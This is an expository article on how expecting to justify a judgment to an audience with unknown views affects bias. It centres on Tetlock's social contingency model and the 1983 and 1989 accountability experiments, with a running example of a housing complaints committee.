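# How expecting to justify a judgment to an audience with unknown views affects bias

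## What accountability means and why the audience should matter

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgments or actions to another person or group, called the audience. Since the early 1980s, experimenters, many of them following the American psychologist Philip Tetlock, have studied how this expectation changes the way people think. People who learn before making a judgment that they must justify it to an audience whose views they do not know tend to think in a more even-handed way. Those who know the audience's views tend to move toward them, and those who have already committed themselves to a position tend to defend it.

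Suppose a member of a housing association's complaints committee has to explain his view of a case to the committee's chair. A tenant says that a building manager ignored three requests to repair a boiler, and the manager says that the tenant refused to let the plumber in. The chair might be new, so that the member has no idea which way she leans. She might already have told him that this tenant complains about everything. Or he might have voted to reject the complaint before he learned that she wanted his reasons. The evidence and the duty to explain are the same in all three situations, but the easiest way to avoid looking foolish in front of the chair is different.

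### The parts of accountability

Accountability covers many arrangements. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter by Tetlock and Mellers on intelligence analysts, defines it by who must answer to whom, for what, under what ground rules, and with what consequences for meeting or missing the standard. In the housing case, the member answers to the chair for his view of the complaint. He could be judged on the reasoning behind it or on whether the ruling survives an appeal. The ground rules might be that she can ask anything and expects him to know the repairs policy. The consequence is probably only her good or bad opinion of him.

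The consequences of a poor account can be very slight and still count. Schori-Eyal, Sobol-Sarag and colleagues (2022), in *Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not*, describe penalties that range from scornful stares to the loss of livelihood, liberty or life.

Scholars of public administration mostly use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* quotes: a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify his conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Tetlock's definition has nearly the same parts, but Bovens describes an arrangement between two parties, while the psychologists describe an expectation in one person's head. A committee member who wrongly believes that the chair will question him is accountable only in the psychological sense. If his decisions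 instead go to a review panel he has never heard of, he is accountable only in Bovens's sense, and the panel can hardly affect how he thinks. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022), an experimental study of professional regulators, calls the expectation "felt accountability", which is the kind at issue in the experiments.

Accountability is also easily confused with related conditions, such as being observed. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, acknowledge that their method partly involves observation, because they told accountable participants that a coming discussion would be taped, and a tape recorder is a standard way of making people self-conscious. But they were told this whatever the audience's politics, and whether they wrote down their thoughts before or after taking a stand, so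 self-consciousness alone cannot explain why their responses differed across those situations.

Expecting to communicate a view is different from expecting to justify it. In experiments that the psychologist Robert Zajonc published in 1960, participants expected to pass their views on to a third party who had no other information about the subject. Briefing such a listener requires a clear story, while justifying a view to someone who may know more requires answers to their questions. Tetlock and colleagues report that people who expect to transmit a view become more prone to at least one error, reading too much of a person's character into behavior that the situation forced on him, and that people who expect to justify a view become less prone to it.

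Accountability also differs from a financial incentive. A bonus for accuracy gives a person a reason to be right, but he doesn't have to answer to anyone or explain how he reached his judgment. The thesis *The social context of accountability* separated the two by having some raters of job performance expect feedback on their justifications and others expect a reward. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that participants in several experiments on "outcome accountability" never met anyone and only received bonuses for good results. By the definition used here, those bonuses are an incentive, not accountability. Raising the stakes in other ways is no substitute either. Tetlock and colleagues note that stressing the importance of a task has made people more overconfident, whereas accountability made them less so.

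### Tetlock's social contingency model

Tetlock proposed his account of these effects in a 1985 chapter, partly to make sense of findings that looked contradictory. Accountability seemed to make people conformist in some studies, open-minded in others and stubborn in others. Negotiators who had to answer to constituents found it harder to compromise, apparently because they did not want to look weak. People in other experiments became more willing to revise a first impression when they expected to justify it. In a 1979 experiment by Frederick Fox and Barry Staw, decision makers with insecure jobs and a skeptical board of directors were the most likely to put more resources into a policy that was already failing.

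The social contingency model rests on two assumptions about motives. The first is that people want the approval and respect of those to whom they answer. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of the 1985 chapter, reports that Tetlock compared such a person to a politician who always has a constituency to keep. The motive need not be cynical. *Accountable for What?* (Aleksovska, 2021) lists protecting one's self-image as a motive, alongside protecting power and money and avoiding sanctions. The second assumption is that people save mental effort where they can. Together, these assumptions imply that someone facing an audience will look for the easiest position that the audience will accept. The rest of the model concerns what that position is in a given situation.

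Suppose first that the member knows what the chair thinks and has not yet taken a stand. Her view is the easiest acceptable position for him to adopt. Instead of weighing the boiler letters against the plumber's visit, he can lean toward rejecting the complaint and read just enough of the file to find a reason. Tetlock calls this shortcut the acceptability heuristic. It produces a strategic attitude shift, a movement of one's stated position toward the audience's known position. The shift is often less calculated than its name suggests. Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that some people shift without noticing, while others do so deliberately and revert once the audience has gone.

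If the member doesn't know the chair's opinion, he has no position to copy. She may ask why he discounted three written requests, or why a tenant who wanted heating turned a plumber away, and he wants an answer ready for either question. So he looks for the weak points in whatever he is inclined to say. This is preemptive self-criticism, which means anticipating the objections critics might raise and weighing them before taking a position. The member need not care about the truth or the tenant to do this. On this model, he thinks harder because he can't just copy the chair's view, and he considers both sides because he can't tell which side her questions will come from.

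Once he has voted, moving to the chair's view would look spineless, and dwelling on the case against his own vote would only give his critic arguments. Tetlock and colleagues expected people in this position to put most of their effort into defensive bolstering, which means generating reasons why a position already taken is right. They attributed this to two pressures. One is the private discomfort of having done something that one now half doubts, which should make people's thoughts more one-sided even if nobody will ever ask for their reasons. The other is the wish to look competent in front of the audience. They therefore predicted that commitment would simplify people's thinking somewhat, and that commitment plus accountability would simplify it more.

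The model is less simple than this description suggests, as its authors acknowledged. People facing an unknown audience can still take the easy option of moving to the middle. A member who says that both parties bear some responsibility limits how far the chair can disagree with him, and he can do this without reading the file. His answer looks just like a balanced judgment, so an experimenter has to examine people's reasoning as well as their verdicts to tell the two apart.

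A similar doubt applies to known audiences. The member may shift toward the chair's view by reflex, or he may try to imagine how she sees the case, come to find her reasons vivid, and sincerely change his mind. Tetlock and colleagues varied the order of the tasks in their 1989 experiment to separate these possibilities. A reflexive shift should appear whether or not people have had time to set out their thoughts first, but a shift that comes from taking the audience's perspective should be much stronger when they have. People can also mix the strategies. For example, they might guess an unknown audience's view and edge toward it while still preparing for objections. The experiments Tetlock published in 1983 and the 1989 experiment broadly supported the main predictions.

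If the model is right, an organization can get better deliberation by not revealing what its leaders want. Tetlock recognized this in 1985. According to Psych Safety, he singled out multiple advocacy, a proposal by the political scientist Alexander George in which people from different parts of an organization debate a question in a structured way. A crucial ingredient is that the top leadership's views stay unknown.

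Aleksovska extends the idea from people to rules. She argues that a detailed rule works like an audience whose views are known, because it gives a civil servant a ready-made position to defend, while a vague standard works like one whose views are unknown. Her two experiments did not clearly support this, though they gave tentative signs that people put more effort into a decision when they were held accountable to general standards.

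### When accountability should produce self-criticism

Tetlock told Beck that most forms of accountability do nothing good for judgment, and that only rather specialized, carefully built forms make people more self-critical. In 1999 he and the psychologist Jennifer Lerner reviewed the experiments and set out what those forms have in common. People must learn, before they form an opinion, that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience must also be reasonably well informed, interested in accuracy, more interested in the process of judgment than in any particular outcome, and legitimate, meaning it has a good reason to ask.

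The list of conditions often circulates in a shorter form. City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, a discussion of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's book *The Righteous Mind*, lists three: advance notice, unknown views, and an audience that people believe to be well informed and interested in accuracy. It leaves out process and legitimacy. The difference matters because many real institutions would meet the conditions on the shorter list but not all of those on the longer one.

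The timing condition follows from the model, since a person who has already taken a position has a reason to defend it. A second reason may apply even to people who have said nothing aloud. Someone who reads a file casually forms an impression from the first few pages and interprets the rest in light of it. If he learns only afterward that he must justify his conclusion, he can reconsider it, but he has to rely on his slanted memory of the evidence. This would explain a result that Psych Safety recounts from one of Tetlock's studies, in which people read about a murder trial. Accountability made them rely less on their preconceptions only if they knew of it before they saw the evidence.

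People who don't know their audience's views can't take the easy option of agreeing with them. This applies only if the views are hard to guess. A committee chair who has said nothing about a new complaint but rejected the last nine is effectively an audience with known views.

An ill-informed audience makes the low-effort options available again. If the chair has not read the file and never will, a confident summary will satisfy her, and there is no point in preparing for an objection she could not think of. The same goes for a well-informed audience that does not care about accuracy. If the chair mainly wants the committee to look tough, or to finish by five, a member who has worked that out will go back to conforming. Interest in accuracy therefore matters partly because it means the audience has no other preference to cater to.

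An audience's interest in process matters because the member controls how he reads the file, but not whether the tenant later produces a recording that nobody knew about. If he will have to describe how he reached his view, he must be able to defend how he read the file, which gives him a reason to read it well. Patil and colleagues also report a suggestion that answering only for results raises stress until thinking becomes rigid, while answering for procedure reassures people that they are safe as long as they have worked defensibly. Experiments have tended to favor process accountability, though with exceptions.

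The requirement that the audience's views be unknown seems to apply to its opinions about method as well as its opinions about the case. In most of the laboratory studies, according to Patil and colleagues, participants did not know which procedures their evaluators considered good. But offices usually have an approved procedure that everyone knows. A member who knows that the chair likes to see a completed checklist can satisfy the chair by completing one.

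Legitimacy is the condition that does the most active harm when it is missing. Lerner and Tetlock warned, in a passage that Beck quotes, that people who sense an illegitimate audience trying to influence their beliefs may assert their own views "even more vigorously" or disengage from the task. Tetlock told Beck that people have to respect the audience. Small cues probably affect whether they see it as legitimate. Patil and colleagues observe that a word or two can turn a request into a demand ("we ask that you explain" against "you will be required to explain") or make curiosity sound like prosecution, and that people react badly to controls that portray them as lazy or incompetent. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers*, a 2026 paper, proposes that accountability will work less well on teachers, or make them defensive, if they think the people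 reviewing their work are only going through the motions or looking for someone to punish.

### Measuring complexity, which is not the same as being right

Testing whether an unknown audience makes people think about both sides requires a measure of thinking that does not depend on the position they reach. Researchers usually use integrative complexity, a score from 1 to 7 that trained readers give to a piece of text based on its differentiation and integration. Differentiation is the number of distinct perspectives or considerations the writer recognizes. Integration is how far the writer connects them, for example by saying when one outweighs another. Integration requires differentiation because a writer must recognize at least two considerations to connect them.

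Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the scale with participants' responses on capital punishment. The writer of a response that scored 1 called it barbaric, said that a civilized society does not kill to avenge crimes, however evil, and wondered why some people find this hard to understand. The writer of one that scored 3 began "I'm of two minds on this issue," then said that some crimes deserve the ultimate penalty and that imperfect courts might execute an innocent person, without connecting the two thoughts. The writer of one that scored 5 said that much depends on whether one takes the victims' or the criminals' point of view, allowed that leniency is sometimes justified, and supported the death penalty only when guilt is beyond doubt and the crime is especially vicious. Even scores mark transitions between levels. A score of 7 requires a grasp of complex trade-offs between values, and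 no participant received one.

Two people scored the responses and agreed closely (a correlation of .87). One of them did not know the hypotheses or which condition each response came from.

Scorers look only at the structure of a response. The example that scored 1 opposes the death penalty and the one that scored 5 supports it, but a flat demand for an eye for an eye would also score 1. In practice, the score is still somewhat related to opinion. Participants in the 1989 study listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones. Those who listed more conservative thoughts tended to score higher on complexity (a correlation of .34), while listing more liberal thoughts did not go along with higher scores. Tetlock and colleagues explain that conservative thoughts often qualified an otherwise liberal argument, and qualifications raise the score. In a mostly conservative group, liberal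 thoughts would probably be the ones that went along with higher complexity.

A complex judgment can also be wrong. Suppose the plumber's own log, in the housing file, shows that he never went to the building. A member who writes "The plumber never came, so the manager's story is false and I uphold the complaint" would score about 1. A colleague who reflects at length on how the tenant and the manager must have felt, and proposes to apportion the blame by how clearly each communicated, might score 5 but has missed the fact that decides the case. Weighing more considerations helps only if they are relevant. Tetlock and Mellers include among the perverse effects of accountability a greater tendency to be distracted by information with little bearing on the question. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* accordingly treats accuracy, correct recall of the facts, integrative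 reasoning and freedom from bias as four separate measures.

Anticipating objections does not guarantee a fair judgment. A member who hopes to rent the tenant's flat could anticipate every objection the chair might raise and still, without noticing it, give the manager the benefit of each doubt. According to City Ethics, Haidt criticizes Tetlock's experiments for leaving out self-interest and strong emotion, which make people want a particular answer. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (Lu, Miazek and Bocian, 2025) included self-interest by asking people to judge wrongdoers whose wrongs had benefited them. Accountability did not make their judgments less lenient.

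## Experiments that varied the audience's views and the timing of commitment

Tetlock tested the first two predictions of his model in *Accountability and complexity of thought* (1983). Some participants expected to justify their opinions to a person they knew to be liberal or conservative, and others to a person whose opinions they did not know. According to Psych Safety, those who knew the person's politics moved their stated positions toward that person's, and their thinking became no more complex. Those who did not know kept their positions but thought in more complex ways, apparently because they were trying to anticipate criticism.

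Tetlock and colleagues recall from this earlier work that, among people who knew the audience's politics, those who resisted shifting toward its views thought about the issues in more complex ways than those who shifted. This fits the model, since someone who plans to disagree with a listener also has to prepare for objections. But the experimenters did not assign anyone to resist, so people who already saw several sides of an issue may have felt better able to defend an unwelcome opinion.

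In 1989, Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger published an experiment that tested the third prediction, that people defend a position once they have taken it. To test this, they had some participants take a stand before setting out their thoughts.

### The design of the 1989 experiment

The experimenters randomly assigned 325 participants to eight groups and asked everyone about the same four policies: affirmative action quotas, a freeze on new American and Soviet nuclear weapons, capital punishment for especially brutal crimes, and charging tuition at the University of California. The university charged only fees for services such as student health care and sports at the time, so tuition would have raised the participants' bills substantially.

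The groups differed in the audience they expected. About a quarter of the participants expected none. The experimenter told them that no one could trace their answers, that researchers at another institution would analyze the data, and that they should label their pages with a five-digit number they chose themselves. Another quarter were told that they would later have to explain and justify their opinions to another participant, on tape, but learned nothing about that person's views. The rest were told the same thing but also learned the other participant's politics. Half of them were told that this person was a liberal who supported affirmative action and the nuclear freeze and opposed capital punishment and tuition, and the other half that the person was a conservative who took the opposite side on all four issues.

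The groups also differed in the order of two tasks. Half of the participants had five minutes to list their thoughts and feelings about each issue and then rated the policy on three seven-point scales (unfair to fair, foolish to wise, bad to good). The other half rated the policies first and listed their thoughts afterward. The ratings served as the commitment, because the experimenter told accountable participants that their partner would see the ratings and that the conversation would focus on them.

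The lists of thoughts were more private, because in the published procedure accountable participants received the same promise of confidentiality about what they wrote as everyone else. If they believed it, they probably did not write more complex lists for the partner to see, though they may well have been rehearsing for the conversation.

Tetlock and colleagues scored each list of thoughts for integrative complexity and, with a cruder measure, for one-sidedness. For the cruder measure, two judges who did not know where the thoughts came from sorted them into liberal, conservative and neutral, and the experimenters divided the larger of the liberal and conservative counts by the total. Someone who listed three liberal thoughts, one conservative and one neutral would score 3/5, or 0.60, and someone whose thoughts all favored one side would score 1. More complex lists were usually less one-sided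 (a correlation of −.80).

The table gives the group means for complexity and attitudes. Complexity scores can range from 1 to 7. Attitude scores are averaged over the four policies and can range from 1 (most conservative) to 7 (most liberal). "Before" and "after" refer to whether participants listed their thoughts before or after rating the policies.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts before | Complexity, thoughts after | Attitude, thoughts before | Attitude, thoughts after |
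|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

### What an unknown audience changed

People who listed their thoughts first and did not know their partner's views scored highest on complexity, at 2.05. They scored 0.49 points above people who expected no partner. Judging by the reported test statistic, that gap is about 0.87 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call large. They also scored clearly above people who expected a liberal or a conservative partner, so having to justify an opinion was not enough by itself to produce the high score. These differences are the experiment's main evidence for preemptive self-criticism.

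The thinking was still simple in absolute terms. A score of 2 marks the transition between seeing one side of an issue and seeing two. If every list had scored either 1 (one side only) or 3 (two sides, with no connection between them), a mean of 1.56 would indicate that 28 percent of the lists included a second side, and a mean of 2.05 would indicate that about 53 percent did. The real lists included other scores, but with a mean this low, they could have contained only a little of the weighing and connecting that earns a 5. The unknown audience seems mostly to have made people more likely to mention the other side at all.

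People who expected to justify their views to an audience with unknown views listed as many thoughts per issue as people with no audience, but their individual lists were less one-sided (0.75 against 0.82). They listed an average of 1.64 liberal and 0.89 conservative thoughts, compared with 1.75 and 0.78 for people with no audience, for a total of 2.53 in both groups.

People facing an unknown audience had a mean attitude of 4.68, against 4.80 for people with no audience. If everyone had moved halfway to the midpoint of 4, the mean would have fallen to 4.40. So they moved toward the middle of the scale only slightly, if at all, and too little to account for the change in how they thought. The paper's discussion describes these participants as arriving at "balanced, middle-ground policy stands," which fits their lists of thoughts better than their ratings.

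The effect was statistically significant on three of the four issues. On the fourth, tuition, there was only a tendency in the predicted direction. Tuition was the policy that would most obviously have cost the participants money, so one possibility is that an unknown audience improves people's thinking less when they have something to lose. But this is a single issue in an experiment that was not about self-interest, and participants may have had less to say about university finance than about the death penalty.

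A more recent undergraduate thesis, Ploger's *The Effect of Accountability on Dialectical and Elaborative Complexity* (2018), failed to reproduce the main result. Ploger asked 185 students for their views on abortion, immigration, climate change and gun ownership. Some expected complete anonymity, and others expected to explain their views to a person whose opinions they did not know. The accountable students did not write with reliably greater integrative complexity (p = .324). Ploger also tested whether their complexity came more from weighing different viewpoints against each other than from elaborating a single one, and found no difference.

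This null result from one student thesis doesn't refute the earlier finding, since it could come from a weak manipulation or from chance. The two groups may also have ended up with different kinds of people, because significantly more students dropped out of the accountable group than the anonymous one (p = .007). If those who left felt torn about abortion or guns, the accountable group would have lost some of its most complex answers, but if they had thought least about the issues, the bias would run the other way. Still, Ploger's result is a reason to be less confident that just mentioning a future conversation will make people think about both sides.

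### Thinking after taking a stand

The "after" column for complexity is nearly the reverse of the "before" column. People who had already rated the policies and expected nobody to question them scored 1.64. All three accountable groups scored lower: 1.39 with an unknown audience, 1.32 with a liberal one and 1.47 with a conservative one. Expecting an unknown audience went with the most complex thinking before a commitment and some of the simplest after it, a difference of 0.66 points.

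The evidence for a drop is weakest for the conservative audience. Tetlock and colleagues report p = .05 for the drop from 1.64 to 1.47, but their test statistic gives that value only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A conventional two-sided test would give about .10. The evidence for the other two audiences is much stronger.

The content of the lists also suggests defensive bolstering. Most participants leaned liberal, and those who rated the policies before writing listed more liberal thoughts per issue than those who wrote first (2.16 against 1.72). Their thoughts also matched their ratings more closely. The correlation between liberal thoughts and liberal attitudes was .74 when people rated first and .60 when they wrote first, and the correlations for conservative thoughts changed similarly.

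Commitment lowered the complexity of people's thinking only when they expected to defend that commitment. Contrary to the model's prediction, it had no significant effect on people who did not have to answer to anyone. Their complexity scores were 1.56 when they wrote first and 1.64 when they rated first.

Unaccountable people may still have engaged in some self-justification. Those who rated the policies first listed 2.26 liberal thoughts per issue, against 1.75 for those who wrote first, while the number of conservative thoughts hardly differed. Those who rated first seem to have added reasons for their own side while still considering the other. An anonymous rating may also have been too slight a commitment to cause much private discomfort, since the instructions had promised participants that nobody would ever connect them with their ratings.

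Private discomfort may still have affected the accountable groups. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that expecting a conversation may make people more self-aware, and so more bothered by inconsistency between what they have said and what they think. The experiment cannot separate this discomfort from the wish to look competent in front of the partner.

### What the order of the tasks does not show

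Tetlock and colleagues varied when participants reported their thoughts, not when they learned about the coming conversation. Every accountable participant learned about it before rating anything. This is called pre-decisional accountability, meaning that people learn they will be accountable before they form or state a judgment. With capital punishment this is only possible to a degree, since many people probably already had an opinion.

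The score of 1.39 therefore measures what people wrote after they had taken a stand, not how they thought while choosing it. Some may have considered several objections, marked the scale, and then written down only the reasons for their answer. Nobody in the experiment took a stand and then learned that they would have to justify it. Tetlock's murder-trial study, which varied when people learned that they were accountable, is better evidence on that question.

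The result still matters for anyone who designs a procedure. Suppose the housing association warns its committee members in advance that the chair will want their reasons, but its form puts the verdict box above the space for reasons. The warning comes early enough, but a member who has ticked the box before he starts writing is in the same position as the participants who rated the policies first, and he will probably write down the case for his verdict. Moving the reasons above the verdict might bring out more opposing arguments, but it wouldn't help with a member who decides before he starts writing.

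### Moving toward a known audience

People who listed their thoughts first shifted their attitudes toward those of the partner they expected to meet. Their mean attitude on a seven-point scale was 5.49 when the partner was liberal and 4.37 when the partner was conservative, compared with 4.80 when they expected to meet nobody. This gap of more than a point between the two audiences, on policies that people had presumably argued about before, is clear evidence of strategic attitude shifts.

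People who rated the policies first gave nearly the same ratings whatever their partner's views. Their means were 4.71 with a liberal partner and 4.67 with a conservative one, and the differences among the four audience conditions were not significant. This surprised Tetlock and colleagues, because an automatic shift toward the partner's views would have appeared whether people rated the policies before or after writing. People conformed only after they had spent several minutes writing about the issue.

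The thoughts that participants listed suggest how their attitudes shifted. Participants who expected no partner listed an average of 0.78 conservative and 1.75 liberal thoughts per issue. Those who expected a liberal partner listed fewer conservative thoughts (0.49), while those who expected a conservative partner listed slightly more (0.93) and fewer liberal ones (1.49). When Tetlock and colleagues controlled statistically for the numbers of liberal and conservative thoughts, the shift in attitudes shrank but didn't disappear. They concluded that people had tried to understand the partner's perspective and had adopted some of it.

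The results could also mean that people spent the time looking for things they could comfortably say to a liberal, then rated the policies in line with what they had just written. This would also take some effort, but it is not the same as trying to understand someone. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because each participant rated the policies only once and knew that the partner would see the ratings. A second, private rating a week later would have helped to show whether anyone had really changed their mind.

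The part of the shift that remained after the statistical control may also have been the reflex that the authors originally had in mind. So the result is evidence against a purely effortless shift, but some of the shifting may still have been effortless. Giving people more time to reflect is a common remedy for hasty conformity in organizations, but the result suggests that it may make them conform more if they use the time to reason their way to the boss's point of view.

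Most participants were liberal, which complicates the comparison between the two audiences. Agreeing with a liberal partner also meant agreeing with nearly everyone around them. Participants moved 0.69 points toward a liberal partner and 0.43 toward a conservative one, and the authors think the liberal atmosphere probably limited movement to the right.

The same atmosphere may explain which participants thought carefully when they disagreed with their partner. Among those expecting a liberal partner, participants who took more conservative positions wrote somewhat more complex lists (a correlation of .24). Participants who took liberal positions in front of a conservative showed no such tendency. Tetlock and colleagues attributed this to the surroundings, not to any difference in how liberals and conservatives think. A liberal student who disagreed with a conservative partner could count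 on most other students to agree with her, while a conservative who disagreed with a liberal was outnumbered and had more reason to have answers ready.

One-sidedness, the cruder measure, is misleading here. Before committing themselves, people who expected a conservative partner wrote lists that were about as balanced as those of people with an unknown audience (0.74 and 0.75), but less complex (1.76 and 2.05). The balance could reflect conformity as easily as self-criticism. A liberal who adds a few conservative thoughts to suit a conservative listener makes her list more balanced, whether or not she has considered how those thoughts bear on her own view. This is a good reason to rely on the complexity scores where the two measures disagree.

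Nervousness does not explain the differences between audiences. Accountable participants felt more nervous than unaccountable ones (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale) and more uncomfortable with the experiment, regardless of the audience's politics or which task came first. They also reported liking the experiment more and having more fun. Personality did not explain much either. Dogmatic people wrote simpler lists but were no more likely than others to bolster their positions. Socially anxious people reportedly wrote more complex lists for an unknown audience and simpler ones after committing themselves in front of a conservative. However, each of those two groups had only about forty people, and most of the other personality predictions failed. The paper also prints the correlation for the unknown audience with a minus sign, which contradicts its text.

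### Paying more for a failing policy

*The Trapped Administrator* (Fox and Staw, 1979) simulated the risk of losing a job, a higher stake than the awkward conversation that participants risked in the 1989 experiment. According to Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti's *The Escalation of Commitment to a Course of Action*, a summary of a review that Staw published in 1981, business students played administrators who had to decide how much money to put into a policy. Some had insecure jobs, and some had introduced the policy against severe resistance. After the policy went badly, students in both situations at once were the most likely to commit more resources to it.

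The standard advice in this situation is to ignore sunk costs, meaning money that can't be recovered, and to ask only whether further spending will pay off. Staw's earlier work suggested that people find this hard because they want to prove to themselves that the original decision was right. The 1979 experiment added the wish to look competent to others. Tetlock later included both the private and the public pressure in his account of defensive bolstering, and Tetlock and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of it. They describe accountable participants as finding it harder than unaccountable ones to write off what they had spent and admit a mistake.

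This evidence about accountability is somewhat indirect, because the conditions that Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti list varied how threatening the administrator's position was, not whether he had to answer to anyone. The outcome was an amount of money, so it doesn't show how the students thought. A student might have convinced himself that the policy was about to recover. Or he might have seen that it probably wouldn't and paid anyway, because an administrator whom the board will dismiss for failing has little to lose from another attempt. In the second case, his judgment isn't biased, although his employer is no better off. The 1989 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, by contrast, examined people's thoughts but never gave them a costly mistake to defend.

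Audiences may also reward persistence. Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti report another study from the same line of research, in which people rated administrators who had either stuck to one course or switched between several. Those who stayed consistent and eventually succeeded were rated highest, above what either consistency or success would have earned alone. If boards and voters judge this way, an administrator who refuses to change course under criticism is right about what his audience rewards.

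In one of Staw's experiments, people cut back their investment in a failing project when its future looked bleak, but continued to invest heavily when they could blame the failure on an outside cause and had some hope of recovering the losses. They apparently needed a respectable explanation for continuing. One would expect this if they were preparing to justify themselves, since a person can tell a board that the market collapsed and will come back.

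Staw's review suggested several remedies, including seeking advice from outsiders, giving people more credit for experimenting, and replacing the person in charge of the money after a serious loss. On Tetlock's model, replacing that person should work well. The successor faces the same skeptical board but has no earlier decision to defend, and can even look good by finding fault with the predecessor's decision.

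### Answering to two audiences who disagree

Real decision makers often know exactly what their audiences think, but the audiences disagree. Suppose the housing committee member must explain his view to both a chair who always believes the manager and a tenants' representative who always believes the tenant. He knows both opinions, but adopting either one will annoy the person who holds the other.

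In *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, Green, Penny Visser and Tetlock (2000) examined this situation using arguments about free trade. Some participants read strong arguments for one side and weak arguments for the other, while others read strong arguments for both. They then expected their views to stay anonymous, or expected to justify them to an audience that favored free trade, or to both that audience and one that opposed it. Participants thought in the most complex ways when they had read strong arguments for both sides and expected to answer to both audiences.

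This helps clarify why complexity rose in the 1983 and 1989 experiments only when people did not know the audience's views. Green's participants knew their audiences' views but, like people facing an unknown audience, could not satisfy their listeners by copying a position. In the model, then, keeping a leader's opinion quiet probably matters because it stops people from copying that opinion, and adding a second audience with the opposite opinion can have the same effect.

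The arguments mattered as well as the audiences. If the plumber's log proves that he never visited the building, the committee member can side with the tenant and show the log to the chair. The member needs a complicated position only if both stories are hard to dismiss. Opposed audiences are therefore unlikely to produce much careful thought about a one-sided case. Perhaps they shouldn't, since a compromise between a good argument and a bad one can easily be worse than the good argument.

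Many participants tried to avoid making the decision. Green and her coauthors studied three ways of doing this: passing the decision to someone else, putting it off, and leaving the situation altogether. They classed all three as low-effort tactics because each spares people the work of reaching a judgment. But participants who faced two opposed audiences were willing to escape even in ways that took relatively more time and energy. This doesn't fit very well with the idea that people mainly want to save effort. It fits better with the model's other assumption, that people want the approval of those they answer to, since these participants had no obvious way to get it from both audiences.

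The 1989 procedure gave people no way to avoid or postpone a judgment. They had to rate each of four issues, so even those who would have preferred to pass the question on had to think about it. A committee member can usually ask for a surveyor's report, propose delaying the case until next month, or cite a conflict of interest. Some of Ploger's accountable students probably avoided a judgment in a similar way by dropping out. In an organization, an accountability rule may appear to produce careful reasoning partly because people who dreaded giving their reasons have arranged for someone else to decide.

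## Experiments on errors in weighing evidence

Tetlock and his coauthors tested whether accountability makes judgments better as well as more complex by giving participants tasks on which most people make a known mistake. Participants who expected to justify their answers were less prone to the mistake in three studies published between 1983 and 1987, but more prone to it in a fourth published in 1989.

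### First impressions in a murder trial

People who receive evidence a piece at a time often give too much weight to what comes first, which psychologists call a primacy effect. A juror who hears the prosecution's case first may decide that the defendant looks guilty, and then interpret the alibi as a guilty person's excuse. Some studies find the opposite, a recency effect, in which people give too much weight to the latest evidence. Both effects make the verdict depend partly on the order of the evidence, which has nothing to do with guilt.

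In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), Tetlock had participants read the evidence in a murder case and judge the defendant's guilt. Some read the incriminating evidence first, and others started with the evidence for the defense. One group did not expect to justify their judgment. Another learned before reading the evidence that they would have to justify it. The rest learned this after reading the evidence but before giving their judgment.

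People with no audience showed a primacy effect. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) recount in *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect* that the effect disappeared among people who learned beforehand that they were accountable, and that these people also remembered the evidence better. Ruscio (2000) reports in *The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction* that people who learned afterward that they were accountable judged no differently from those with no audience.

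The timing matters because accountability could change how people think or only what they are willing to say, a distinction that Tetlock and Mellers also draw for intelligence analysts. A participant who is privately sure of the defendant's guilt might report a milder opinion because it is easier to defend. If enough people did this, the verdicts of those who read the evidence in different orders would move closer together, and the primacy effect would seem to shrink even though accountability had not changed how anyone weighed the evidence.

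But everyone who expected an audience had the same reason to soften their stated opinion, whether they had learned of the audience early or late. Moving a rating toward the middle of a scale takes no effort and no memory of the evidence, so the people who learned late could easily have done it, but their judgments didn't change. Expecting an audience must therefore have removed the primacy effect mostly while people were reading.

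This argument has a weak point, because people who learned late that they would have to justify their judgments had probably already formed an opinion and may have wanted to defend it. If some of them softened their views and others held them more firmly, the two tendencies could have canceled out. The comparison also relies on finding no difference between two groups, and an experiment can easily miss a small difference. It rules out the simplest version of the idea that accountability changes only what people say, but not every version.

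Other experiments from the same year give some support to the idea that people think differently. In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) studied primacy effects, ethnic stereotyping and numerical anchoring (staying too close to the first number considered) in 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers. The researchers proposed that all three errors happen when people stop looking for other explanations too soon, and that time pressure should make the errors worse while fear of being wrong should reduce them. Tetlock and Mellers cite this work as evidence that accountability makes people take evidence against their hypothesis more seriously. If this account is right, when an organization demands reasons by the end of the day, the demand should reduce these errors but the deadline should increase them.

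Accountability doesn't always stop people from favoring an early impression. INFORMS's *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions* (2000) describes an experiment in which auditors and salespeople distorted new information to favor whichever option was already ahead. Holding them accountable reduced the distortion to a limited extent among the salespeople, but not among the auditors.

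### Blaming character and being too sure

Tetlock's 1985 experiment concerned the error of inferring too much about a person's character from behavior that the situation forced. Psychologists call this error the overattribution effect or, as in Gilbert and Malone's *The Correspondence Bias* (1995), the correspondence bias. In the standard test, participants read an essay arguing one side of a controversial issue and learn that the writer was assigned that side. The essay is therefore poor evidence of what the writer believes, but participants still tend to conclude that the writer holds the position it argues for.

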